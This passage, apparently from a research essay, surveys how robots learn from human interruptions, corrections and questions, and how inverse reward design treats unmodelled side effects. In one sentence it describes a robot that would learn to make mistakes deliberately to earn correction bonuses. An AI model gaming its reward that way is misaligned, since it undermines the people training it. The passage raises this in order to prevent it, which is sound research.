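People can also correct a robot by pushing it. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, describe earlier work by Bajcsy and others, in which people trained a robot arm by pushing it while it moved. The robot compares the path it had planned with the path the person pushed it onto. Let φ be a list of a path's features, such as its length and how much carpet it covers, and let w be the cost the robot assigns to one unit of each. A typical update, written for costs, is

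w ← w + η · (φ(planned) − φ(corrected))

where η sets how fast the robot learns. Whatever the planned path had more of becomes more costly, and whatever the corrected path had more of becomes less costly.

This example uses invented numbers for the errand to the heater. The carpet route takes 10 seconds and covers 4 metres of carpet, and the bare-floor route takes 16 seconds. Each second carries a penalty of 1. Two other features, metres of carpet crossed and metres of carpet crossed with dirty wheels, both start with a penalty of 0. The learning rate η is 0.5, and the time penalty stays fixed to keep the example simple.

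On the first day, the robot's wheels are dirty. It sets off across the carpet, and the owner stops it and pushes it around by the bare floor. The planned route crossed 4 more metres of carpet than the corrected one, all with dirty wheels, so the robot raises two penalties to 2 per metre: one for crossing carpet and one for crossing carpet with dirty wheels. It can't tell which of the two bothered the owner.

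A week later the wheels are clean, but the robot goes the long way round because it now penalises all carpet. The owner is in a hurry and pushes it onto the carpet. The corrected route crosses 4 more metres of carpet than the planned one, but none with dirty wheels, so the penalty for crossing carpet falls back to 0 and the penalty for crossing it with dirty wheels stays at 2.

| | Carpet route, dirty wheels | Carpet route, clean wheels | Bare floor |
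|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| After the first interruption | 26 | 18 | 16 |
| After the second interruption | 18 | 10 | 16 |

After two interruptions, the robot crosses the carpet when its wheels are clean and goes round it when they are dirty, as the owner wants. This works only because the robot already had a feature for dirty wheels. If it could only count metres of carpet, the second interruption would cancel the first, and it would cross with dirty wheels again the next day.

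### Announcing an action and explaining a stop

The robot can make itself easier to interrupt by slowing down before it does anything doubtful. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that attentive trainers typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event. In 0.8 seconds, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 40 centimetres, compared with 8 centimetres at a fifth of that speed.

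The robot can also announce what it is about to do, wait a few seconds, and go ahead unless someone objects. If nobody responds, it crosses the carpet, whereas a robot that had asked a question would stay off until it got an answer.

The decision-theoretic rule can say when an announcement is good enough. As before, let p be the probability of harm, H the harm, B the benefit of the task and c the question cost. Let d be the cost of the announcement in delay and distraction, and v the chance that someone who ought to object does so in time. Announcing beats asking when

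d + p(1 − v)(H − B) < c

Suppose p is 50%, B is 10, c is 2, d is 0.5 and v is 80%. For a damp carton of towels, with H at 15, announcing is worth 4, asking is worth 3, and lifting the carton without doing either is worth 2.5. For glassware, with H at 200, asking is still worth 3, but announcing is worth −14.5 because one objection in five comes too late or not at all. Announcing therefore suits cases where the possible harm is mild and an attentive person is nearby.

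Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to an announcement in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. A person wearing a headset sees a robot arm's planned path drawn in the air in front of the arm, and takes over if the path looks wrong. The preview covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half second. The robot keeps proposing paths during the takeover, and later learns to prefer the person's actions to its own proposals.

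Jiang and colleagues compared this with HG-DAgger, where people react to what the robot has already done. They used four real tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. With five correction episodes in each condition, average success rose from 44.0% to 70.3% with one type of controller and from 57.8% to 76.9% with another. The two methods also train the robot differently, so the preview may not explain the whole gain. In a separate comparison, robots trained on corrections made before an error made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. Early interruptions seem to reduce the problem that Spencer and colleagues found with copied recoveries.

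After a stop, the robot can find out which effect was unwanted. In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the person takes over and explains the correction, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model then proposes a rule with a condition for when the correction applies and a penalty for breaking it. The system checks each rule against all the interruptions of the same kind and revises it if it doesn't fit. From then on, the robot generates several possible movements and picks the one with the lowest penalty.

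With only five to eight corrections per task, Bahety and colleagues' system averaged 61.0% progress on real tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, and the rules carried over to new objects and layouts. The system relies on the person to volunteer the reason for a correction, but a robot could ask for it. In the carpet example, an explanation such as "your wheels are filthy" would have prevented the second interruption.

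The robot can also tell the owner what it has concluded. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that people gave more useful corrections when a screen or headset showed them what the robot had learned. An owner who heard "I will avoid the carpet from now on" could have corrected the robot immediately instead of a week later.

### What recent robots learn from takeovers

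Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Researchers often improve these models by letting people take over during practice, but the corrections may be poorer than Spencer and colleagues assume. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. Their corrections were worse than their own complete demonstrations, and by the end of training the robot had usually found better actions than the ones people had shown it. This is partly because a task can have several good solutions, so a person might steer the arm to grasp an object from the left when it was already learning to grasp from the right.

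Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try. Their robot learns by trial and error, with a small bonus for actions people took while in control. If the bonus also raised the value of the situations leading up to a correction, the robot would learn to make mistakes so that someone would correct it. To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without, and uses only the second to judge what an action leads to.

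They then trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack and to pour coffee beans from a test tube. It completed the first task in 50% of attempts and the second in 70%. The best earlier method had success rates of 0% and 30%, and needed more interruptions. There were only ten attempts at pouring, so the difference on that task is uncertain.

In another test, four people supervised simulated robots. A method that treats an interruption mainly as a penalty for the preceding actions failed to learn in the time available. Emergency stops may be enough in theory, but in practice a robot seems to learn much faster if someone also shows it roughly what to do.

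Success rates like these are weak evidence about side effects. *FailPoint-X* (2026) points out that a robot may succeed more often after this kind of training because it avoids errors or because it recovers from them. Recovery may be fine when the robot drops a bottle, but a robot that crushes a carton of glasses and then cleans up the pieces has also recovered, and the owner has lost the glasses.

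### How quickly people react, and to what

To test people's reactions outside the laboratory, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. It made both planned mistakes, such as leaving out the coffee capsule, and unplanned ones. The 49 participants saw 43 errors and visibly reacted to all but one. The average time to the first reaction was 18.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.6. This wide spread suggests that a few very slow reactions raised the average and that most were faster. Still, a robot moving at half a metre per second covers more than 9 metres in 18.8 seconds. By then it would have crossed the carpet and left the room, so if it attributed the reaction to its last 3 metres of driving, it would link the reaction to the floor outside the room instead of the carpet.

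A robot also shouldn't treat a person's first reaction as a command to stop. Stiber and colleagues found that people smiled at 60% of errors but also in 62% of interactions without errors, so the robot could not use a smile to detect an error. Grimacing and stepping in to help were clearer signs, because the researchers saw them only after errors. Some participants also mistook correct behaviour for an error, such as the robot's deliberately tight grip on the cup, and a robot that learned from their reactions would have loosened its grip.

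People paid less attention to the robot as they got used to it. Three of the seven people who came back for more coffee began to look at their phones or walk away while the robot worked. The same thing happened in six of the 13 interactions with more than one error, although people stepped in to help in nine of the 13. An owner who has watched a robot cross the room 200 times will probably pay it even less attention.

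People may watch a robot more closely if they have an incentive to. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on a study in which 120 people could push a robot at any time. They made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 episodes, some early in the movement and some late. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for its successes. A person at home with a robot vacuum cleaner has less reason to pay attention.

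People may also be watching for a lack of progress rather than for side effects. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, and that the quality of its latest action hardly mattered. A supervisor in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds to free itself. A robot crossing a pale carpet with dirty wheels is still making progress, so its owner would not get this cue. If the robot slowed down at the edge of the carpet, the owner could think it was stuck and push it forward. However, neither study gave people anything to protect, and they might react faster to a stain than to a robot that has stopped making progress.

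The meaning of a person's feedback can also depend on what the robot did before. MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. On the final run, every dog took the same safe but slightly slow route, and people rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 among people who had previously watched the dog cross the green squares, and −18.3 among those who had watched it take the slow route all along. A robot that treated these ratings as fixed opinions of the route would conclude that the route was good from the first group's ratings and bad from the second's.

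### What silence is worth

A robot that treats silence as approval needs an estimate of how often people object when they should. Terashima and colleagues provide some evidence. Their robot took orders and served items in a mock restaurant, where customers could press a single button on a tablet when something went wrong. A language model then worked out what had failed from the order and a list of the robot's actions. The robot completed 43 of 50 tasks with the button and 21 of 38 without it.

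The button accounts for only about half of that improvement. Customers pressed it eight times, and the robot recovered each time. The robot completed another 35 tasks, or 70% of the total, without help, compared with 55% in the first experiment. The two experiments had different participants, and the second group may have given easier orders. Average anxiety was lower with the button, at 2.2 out of 5 compared with 3.1, although most people never used it.

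Customers caught eight of the 15 mistakes that the robot didn't fix on its own. They either didn't notice the other seven or noticed and didn't intervene, and children were especially likely to hold back. These customers were watching closely at a public event, so Terashima and colleagues expect people to catch fewer failures in ordinary use.

Suppose a home robot thinks its owner is equally likely to mind dusty wheels on the carpet or not to mind. If v is the chance that an owner who minds will object, then after one crossing without an objection, the chance that the owner minds is

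(1 − v) / (2 − v)

With a very attentive owner (v = 95%), this is about 5%. With customers who catch eight out of 15 mistakes, it is about 32%. If nobody is at home, it is still 50%. Several uninterrupted crossings are stronger evidence than one, but only if the owner had a fresh chance to notice each time, so the robot learns nothing from ten crossings made while the owner is on holiday.

Feedback that people volunteer may be more informative than their answers to questions. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a robot moved around them. About half could rate the distance it kept whenever they liked. The others got a prompt to rate it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The prompted group gave more ratings (an average of 9.22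 each, compared with 5.24), and a larger share were positive (93%, compared with 78%). But the volunteered ratings much more closely matched how safe people later said they had felt. Workload was about the same in both groups.

This supports learning from interruptions over regular questions, though not very strongly. The prompts came just after the robot had finished a job, which may have put people in a good mood. The prompts were also about whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance". It always stopped before a collision, so people could say yes even if it had made them nervous. Coroiu and colleagues left out four people who gave no feedback, and a robot that treats silence as approval would have counted any of them who were uneasy as content.

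### Small errors that people let pass

Interrupting takes effort, so people tolerate some things they dislike. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a person who steps in only when recent errors add up to more than the person will tolerate. In this model, a more tolerant person interrupts later.

Schmittle and colleagues simulated a small robot following a set path through a house, with a simulated teacher who wanted it to keep away from stairs and chairs. The robot learned to avoid them under a strict teacher, but a tolerant teacher stopped correcting it too early, and it learned to follow the path and ignore the stairs and chairs. The best compromise was a teacher between these two. Spencer and colleagues also found, in simulation, that too much interruption slows learning because the robot never sees the consequences of its mistakes.

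In *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026), a simulated home robot fetches things before anyone asks for them. If it leaves a cereal bowl on the counter when the user wanted it on the dining table, the user may carry the bowl to the table, put it back, or make breakfast at the counter. In the last case, the robot gets no sign that it guessed wrong.

Defenders of the rule can reply that this is often fine. If the owner would rather eat at the counter than move a bowl, the mistake was small, and Spencer and colleagues promise only "good enough" behavior. The reply is weaker for damage that builds up. Few owners would stop a robot over one scuff on a skirting board, but after a year of scuffs the owner has to repaint.

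Robots can partly make up for this by making it easier to object, as with the single button, and by recording what people do afterwards. Patel and Chernova's robot tracks how often the user builds on its work and how often the user undoes it. The robot also needs to learn from its rejected actions. When Patel and Chernova removed those from its training data, the share of the user's work that it saved fell by 14.3 percentage points, and the share it disrupted rose by 19.1.

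### Late stops and absent owners

An interruption can come after the harm is done, so even a robot that learns perfectly from interruptions could break the first fragile thing of each kind. Previews help because the robot can learn from plans the owner rejects as well as from damage. But a 1.5-second preview is useful only to someone who is already looking, and it is far shorter than the average reaction time in the hallway.

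The better reply is to limit the rule to harms that someone can easily undo. The owner can lock a vase in advance, have the robot ask about glassware, and use interruptions for dust, noise and badly placed bowls. This still leaves irreversible harm to things nobody thought to lock, which is the harm the rule was supposed to catch.

The rule also fails if nobody is watching. Patel and Chernova expect home robots to do laundry and tidying while people are out or busy, which is much of the reason to own one. Watching also takes effort, so it isn't quite true that people spend effort only when something goes wrong. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervision requires alertness, and they hadn't yet tested how tiring it is. Answering two questions during an hour-long task may be much less work than watching the whole time.

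A company can have remote staff watch many robots at once, but a private owner usually can't. A home robot could instead check whether anyone is in the room. While the owner is there, it can act, announce actions it is unsure about, and count silence as mild approval. Once the owner leaves, it should stop counting silence as approval, do only what the owner has already seen and accepted, and leave anything new until someone is there to watch.

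## How much questioning people accept

Any rule that has a robot ask questions relies on people's patience. A robot that follows the strict rule in an unfamiliar house could have dozens of questions, and Zhang and colleagues expect people to find that tedious. If they are right, needless questions also do indirect harm, because an owner who has learned to ignore the robot will ignore its question about the vase too. If people are more patient, designers should worry more about questions the robot fails to ask. Several user studies are relevant, although none involves a robot asking about a side effect.

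### Questions compared with silence

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot with a head and two arms. Each concept was a type of paper figure made of two pieces. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher laid out two pieces and told Simon whether they made a house. When Simon asked a question, it requested a particular new example, such as the same figure with a large pink circle at the bottom. Each person taught in four modes:

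- Simon never asked anything.
- Simon asked after every example the teacher labelled.
- Simon asked only after an example that taught it nothing, or once more than 80% of the possible examples would teach it nothing.
- Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

When the robot, Simon, asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it exactly the right concept, and people tended to think it had learned more than it had. Simon learned better in all three modes in which it asked questions. People also enjoyed those modes more and thought the robot more intelligent. The lessons took about as long as those without questions.

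The comparison has two weaknesses. Everyone taught the silent robot first, when they had the least practice. Each mode also used a different concept, and many people judged how easy a mode was by how intuitive they found its concept.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by randomizing the order. Twenty people supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area in three ten-minute sessions. If it got stuck, the supervisor could set a point on a map for it to walk to. Supervisors also had to check the robot's labels for objects in photographs, so they couldn't watch it all the time.

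In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it asked whenever it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had covered no new ground in 10 seconds. In the third it followed a policy learned from simulated missions, and asked mostly when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person could probably help.

| Average per session | Never asked | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
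|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Share of requests that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The silent robot was the most work to supervise, because people had to keep checking whether it was stuck. Several said requests for help saved them from watching constantly. With the learned policy, the robot asked about once a minute, and people reported significantly less workload than with either of the other two policies. Trust did not differ significantly.

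This supports the suggestion that answering a robot's questions can be less work than watching it. In this setting, never asking was also a worse mistake than using a crude rule that asked too much. Going from no requests to 17, about half of them unproductive, lowered average workload by 7.8 points. Replacing those 17 with 10.7 better-chosen ones lowered it by only another 4.3.

The result depends on what people would do if the robot didn't ask. Jiang and colleagues' participants had to supervise, so without requests they would have kept checking the map. A home owner who sends a robot to the heater and goes back to a book isn't supervising, so a robot that doesn't ask creates no work for them until they find the stain. The requests in the study were also about a robot that had stopped making progress, so missing one reduced exploration but damaged nothing.

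People can be patient even with a robot that often asks for help. In *Help, Anyone?*, Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016) had 38 people build Lego models in pairs while a home robot carried bricks and showed them instructions. During a 20-minute phase, a hidden operator made every second trip go wrong. The robot then said it was lost or stuck and asked someone to push it. Faults that people could fix by pushing it did not seem to lower their ratings of the robot's intelligence or likability. However, participants had good reasons to put up with the faults, because they could not finish their models without the robot and the researchers had told them that the study was a test of its navigation.

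Bajones and colleagues also found that the person who had given the last command was most likely to help, followed by whoever was closer. If this also holds for questions, a robot at the edge of the carpet should ask the person who sent it to the heater before it asks anyone else in the room.

### Who decides when the robot may ask

In Cakmak and colleagues' study, people felt significantly less in charge when the robot, Simon, asked a question after every example than in the other modes. They rated control of the lesson from 1 (entirely the teacher's) to 7 (entirely the robot's), and this mode averaged 4.46, or roughly equal control. Some felt bombarded or thought they had become peripheral. Others liked having less to do, and one called this mode "really easy because I didn't have to think".

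At the end, participants had to choose between the mode in which Simon asked when it judged a question useful and the one in which it asked only when invited. Two thirds chose the second. The other third said that letting Simon decide took less effort and felt more balanced. Participants were not offered the mode in which Simon asked every time, so the result shows only which of the two moderate modes they preferred.

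Inviting the robot to ask questions works better for teaching it than for preventing side effects. A teacher knows that the robot has more to learn and can ask whether it has questions. An owner who hasn't thought about the carpet has no reason to invite a question about it, and one who has thought about it could have mentioned it. Even in the study, where people's only task was teaching, some forgot to invite questions.

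A robot could signal that it has a question and let the owner decide when to hear it. The owner could also say in advance which subjects the robot should raise unprompted, such as anything that might break, and which can wait for a weekly review, such as dust.

Cakmak and colleagues told people that they didn't have to do what Simon asked, so the researchers could also measure how often people complied. People answered a larger share of the questions when Simon asked after every example, although the researchers had expected more cooperation when it asked less often.

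The researchers offer two explanations. One is that more of the questions were useless in the less demanding modes. Simon could request a change to only one piece at a time, so it sometimes had to ask for an example it could already classify before it could reach one it couldn't. Some teachers noticed this by testing Simon on the requested example and getting a correct answer. In the mode where Simon chose when to ask, most of the questions people declined were useless. The other explanation is that teachers who had led the lesson from the start were reluctant to give up control later.

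When Simon asked every time, people declined a larger share of the useful questions. So frequent questions may make people less willing to answer useful ones, as designers fear. But useless questions seem to have the same effect, and in this study that effect was strong enough to reverse the overall pattern.

### Questions that achieve nothing

In one experiment, asking made people like the robot less. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 30 students walk to one of four stations while remembering ten words, which they wrote down on arrival. Each station required a pen of a different colour, and a robot had to fetch the right one. Each student did one trial without a question and then 15 in which the robot asked once where they were going. The researchers varied three things:

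- The robot asked from 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres away.
- It asked at the start of the walk or in the middle.
- It named a whole station ("Are you going to…?"), asked about a single shape on the station's sign, or asked the open question "What station are you going to?"

Students recalled about 7.5 of the ten words whether or not the robot asked a question. Their performance was significantly worse only when it asked from 5 metres, when slightly more of the words they wrote down were wrong. Yet they rated the robot as less helpful in every condition with a question, usually by less than one point out of five. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres or used the open question. Whether the robot asked at the start or in the middle made no significant difference.

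People in the other studies liked robots that asked questions, but the students in this one preferred a robot that didn't. The order of the trials isn't enough to explain the difference. Both Cakmak and colleagues and Mannem and colleagues put the session without questions first, but it got the worst ratings in one study and the best in the other. A more likely reason is that the questions had no visible benefit, since a hidden operator made sure the robot brought the right pen whatever the student answered. Students who had just worked with a robot that didn't ask may well have wondered why it had started. By contrast, Simon learned more and Spot explored more when they asked questions.

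Relevance also seems to matter in Jiang and colleagues' study. Multiplying the number of requests by the share that led to useful help gives about eight useful requests per session with the fixed thresholds and seven with the learned policy. Requests that didn't lead to useful help fell from about nine to four, so the learned policy mostly removed those. Because people got both fewer requests and a larger share of useful ones, the study can't show which change made the work easier.

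Side-effect questions are likely to be needless more often than any of these requests. In the invented warehouse, only 16% of the questions prompted by the sensitive damp detector concerned weak cartons. Even with Spot's crude thresholds, a much larger share of requests were needed. If people tolerate a robot whose requests are needed half the time, that is only weak evidence that they would tolerate one whose questions are needed one time in six.

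A question can seem sensible when the robot asks it and still turn out to be needless. A supervisor who feels a damp carton and says "it's fine" can see why the robot asked. Simon's useless questions were different because the robot already had the answers. People may mind questions that seem pointless from the start far more, but none of these studies separates them from questions that only turn out to be needless.

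### Waiting for a good moment

*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a robot can make its requests more welcome by waiting. In a mock factory, people assembled wooden structures and took breaks, while a mobile robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own structures. People could ignore the robot, and it left after two minutes if they did. The analysis covers 42 people in three groups of 14.

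For one group, the robot asked after a random wait. For another, it used its camera to judge whether the person was free, based on their gaze, posture and nearby objects. For the third, a human observer watched the camera feed and chose when the robot should ask.

| | Random | Camera | Human observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Requests made while the person was assembling | 41% | 32% | 4% |
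| Requests ignored (median per person) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait for help if the robot arrived during assembly (median) | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Rating for timing and considerateness (median, out of 10) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The first two groups got nearly the same number of requests, but people rated the robot with the camera as much more considerate. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the timing of requests matters separately from their frequency. The camera's other advantages over random timing are less certain, since the difference in ignored requests was not significant and the shorter wait for help was only marginally significant.

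Waiting for a good moment also delays the question. When the robot arrived during assembly, the human observer held it back for an average of 176 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the random robot. A home robot can wait three minutes to ask about dust on a carpet, but a robot with a carton in its gripper may not be able to. There is also no single right moment for a robot to copy. Two people shared the observer's job under the same instructions, but one never sent the robot in during assembly, while the other sometimes sent it in as people were finishing.

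People completed about the same total number of tasks in all three groups. Banerjee and colleagues point to earlier research in which badly timed messages on a screen slowed people down at computer work, while people doing physical tasks lost little because they could choose when to switch. An owner who is washing up may therefore lose less work to a question than one who is writing a report.

In both this study and the one by Mannem and colleagues, people's opinion of the robot changed while their performance hardly did. A robot that considered only lost work when deciding whether to ask would therefore ask too much. These results suggest that annoyance is a separate drawback of asking. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Gucsi, Tarapore and colleagues, 2020) proposes a framework for social robots that takes annoyance into account when asking about people's preferences.

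Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is close to the person, even if the question may prove unnecessary, because otherwise it may have to ask later from farther away. On the errand to the heater, the robot would ask about the carpet as soon as the owner gives the order, instead of calling out from the edge of the carpet. The owner would answer some needless questions, but each would be less of a nuisance.

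### Short questions, asked together

*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared types of question in two online studies of 20 people each. The participants were Korean volunteers in their twenties and thirties, recruited through the researchers' colleagues and acquaintances. They looked at a picture of a particular object, such as a cabinet, and answered questions a robot might ask to find it.

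In the first study, all 20 participants preferred yes-or-no questions to open ones and answered them faster. But each person had to answer 27 open questions and only 13 yes-or-no questions, so some of them may have preferred the shorter session. Mannem and colleagues' study avoids this problem because their robot asked only one question per trial, and the open question was still the most distracting.

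The second study compared two schedules for asking three yes-or-no questions. In one, people waited nearly three minutes and then got all three questions about five seconds apart. In the other, they got a question about once a minute. People could do other work while they waited. Fourteen of the 20 preferred to get the questions together. This is only weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if people had no preference.

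Many side-effect questions fit the preferred form. "May I cross the carpet?" needs only a yes or a no, and a robot that plans its whole route in advance can ask about the carpet and the second door together. If it asks in a quick series, each question can still depend on the last answer, so the robot keeps the savings that Zhang and colleagues get from ordering questions well. But a robot can group only the questions it foresees. It won't discover the damp patch until it is in front of the carton, and by then the supervisor may have gone back to other work.

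Kwon and colleagues' questions were easy to answer because the answers were in the picture. An owner deciding about the carpet may have to consider how dirty the wheels are and how hard the wool is to clean. People may be less willing to accept a series of quick questions if each one needs that much thought.

### What people would put up with instead

People may prefer a little damage to being asked a question. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports a survey about a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The researchers recruited participants over the age of 30 online and analysed 180 valid responses (Saisubramanian gives 183 in a talk). About 77% said they would tolerate the spraying, and the average tolerance was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5.

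A parallel survey about self-driving cars suggests that tolerance falls as side effects get worse. About 88% of respondents would accept a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would accept hard braking at stop signs.

Trust may also change over time. About 52% said the wet wall would not affect their trust in the household robot's abilities, but 34% said their trust might suffer if the robot didn't improve. A robot that never asks about mild harms might therefore keep its owners' trust for the first few weeks and then lose the trust of a third of them.

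The three owners in four who would tolerate a wet wall might not all answer "go ahead" if the robot asked about it, because they may still prefer a dry one. The researchers found that people wanted to reduce even mild side effects as far as possible. About 74% said they would put up a protective sheet to prevent the spraying, and nearly two thirds of those would pay $10 for it. People willing to buy and put up a sheet would probably also answer a question, at least once. Saisubramanian also reports that people were generally willing to give the robot feedback or mark out areas where it could work safely, which would answer many of its questions in advance.

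The survey can also give a new robot a starting estimate. Suppose 23% of owners mind a wet wall. With the earlier values for towels and a nearby supervisor, asking becomes worthwhile at 40% if the answer covers one cleaning and at 4% if it covers ten. The robot should therefore ask only if it can reuse the answer.

However, the survey measured attitudes to an imaginary robot, and people may be less forgiving when their own wallpaper gets wet. Respondents also didn't have to choose between a wet wall and being asked a question, which is the choice a robot has to make for them.

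### An experiment with something to lose

None of these studies varied how often a robot asked while a participant's belongings or money were at risk.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | What was at risk without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and colleagues | 24 | How often the robot asked, and who decided | A badly taught concept |
| Bajones and colleagues | 38 | Whether the robot went wrong and asked for help, and people's roles | An unfinished Lego model |
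| Banerjee and colleagues | 42 | Timing | The robot's own building work |
| Mannem and colleagues | 30 | Distance, timing and wording | Apparently the wrong pen, but in fact nothing |
| Jiang and colleagues | 20 | Whether the robot asked, and how it chose when | Unexplored ground |
| Kwon and colleagues | 20 in each of two studies | Wording and spacing | Nothing, since no robot was acting on the answers |

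There is better evidence that timing and relevance affect how people react to a robot's questions than that frequency does. Better timing improved people's opinion of a robot even when it made the same number of requests. Relevance would explain why people welcomed questions in some studies and not in others, but no experiment isolated it. Only Cakmak and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues compared different rates of asking, and in both studies the kind of question also changed. A designer who wants the robot to annoy people less should therefore remove pointless questions and choose better moments to ask before making the robot less cautious.

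The silent robot did worst in both of those studies. This suggests that people will accept a question every minute or so for a short time, if they are already working with the robot and can see that the questions help. But it is little evidence of whether they would accept three questions a day from a home robot, which comes to more than 1,000 a year.

A warehouse experiment could fill much of this gap. The researchers would pack the cartons themselves, so they would know which ones would collapse and could set the number of questions and the amount of damage separately. Participants would do their own paid work nearby and lose part of a bonus for every crushed carton. One group might get two questions a shift and another twenty, and within each group the robot might crush one carton a shift for some people and four for others. Some of the needless questions should be about sound cartons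 that look damp, and others about sound cartons that look dry, to test whether people mind only the questions that seem pointless.

The experiment would have to run for weeks, because people may start to ignore questions only after the novelty has worn off. It should also measure what people do, such as how many questions they ignore and whether they mute the robot, as well as what they say. If 10% of people mute a robot that seldom asks and 20% mute one that often asks, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group, far more than any of these studies had, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

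Fewer people would be enough if each repeatedly chose which robot to work with next. If they were equally happy with a robot that asks 20 questions and crushes one carton and a robot that asks 2 questions and crushes two cartons, they would be willing to answer 18 extra questions to save one carton. The corresponding number assumed earlier for glassware was 95.

A designer could use that number to choose a threshold. In the invented warehouse, moving from the high damp threshold to the low one adds 96 questions and saves eight cartons, or 12 questions per carton. The low threshold therefore suits people who would answer 18 questions to save a carton, but not people who would answer only ten. A home version could use a white mat that the participant has to clean whenever the robot dirties it, making the damage a real nuisance without ruining a carpet.

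## Whether a robot can suspect a harm its model leaves out

The robot will ask about the carpet only if something makes it suspect that the carpet is at risk, however patient people are. How likely it is to suspect this depends on what its model leaves out.

In the easiest case, the model includes the carpet's cleanliness but not whether the robot is allowed to change it. The robot lists the feature as unknown, so under Zhang and colleagues' strict rule it asks when it needs to cross the carpet.

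A missing feature, such as the floor's varnish, is harder, because it never reaches that list.

The robot's model may also include a feature, and the robot may know that the feature matters, but fail to foresee the effect on it. For example, the robot may know that the owner values a glass pitcher but not that the lamp's cord runs through the handle. Locking the pitcher doesn't protect it in this case, because the robot's model predicts that the pitcher will stay put.

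### The stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that a designer writes a reward and checks that the robot behaves well in some test settings. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those settings, but poor evidence about anything absent from them. Suppose the designer tested the home robot in a workshop with concrete and tile floors. The robot would have behaved the same there whether its reward ignored carpet or heavily penalized crossing it, so a robot whose reward ignores carpet shouldn't conclude that carpets don't matter.

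Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote down for each feature, and w the weights the designer really has in mind. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals, such as seconds of travel and metres of carpet, that the robot produces in the test setting when it follows w̃. The robot assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the test setting. Its belief about the true weights is then

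P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is its belief beforehand, β is how good it thinks the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well the other rewards the designer could have written would have scored. In the workshop, the total for carpet is zero under every reward, so the weight on carpet drops out of the calculation. The robot ends up exactly as unsure about carpets as it was at the start.

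The robot then has to use this doubt when it plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it sample plausible weights and choose the plan with the best worst case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sampled penalties for carpet are 0, 0.5 and 3 per metre, that each second adds a penalty of 1, and that the robot can take 10 seconds over 4 metres of carpet or 16 seconds over bare floor. The carpet route's average penalty is about 14.7, below the 16 for bare floor, so a robot that plans by averages takes the carpet. The carpet route's worst-case penalty is 22, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the bare floor.

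"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wanted the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and used a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took the reward literally could drive through the lava, while the cautious one went round it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw readings for each square. The cautious robot still avoided the lava when the designer fitted the reward directly to those readings. Every method did much worse when the robot first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

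Of these results, the harder version comes closest to solving the problem of missing features. The robot doesn't need a category for lava, but lava has to look unusual to its sensors. A varnished floor that its camera can't distinguish from tough laminate would not make it cautious. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still builds the reward from features fixed in advance, whether hand-written or learned. The method also doesn't help with side effects the robot fails to predict. If the robot expects a pitcher to stay put, doubt about the pitcher's value won't make it more cautious.

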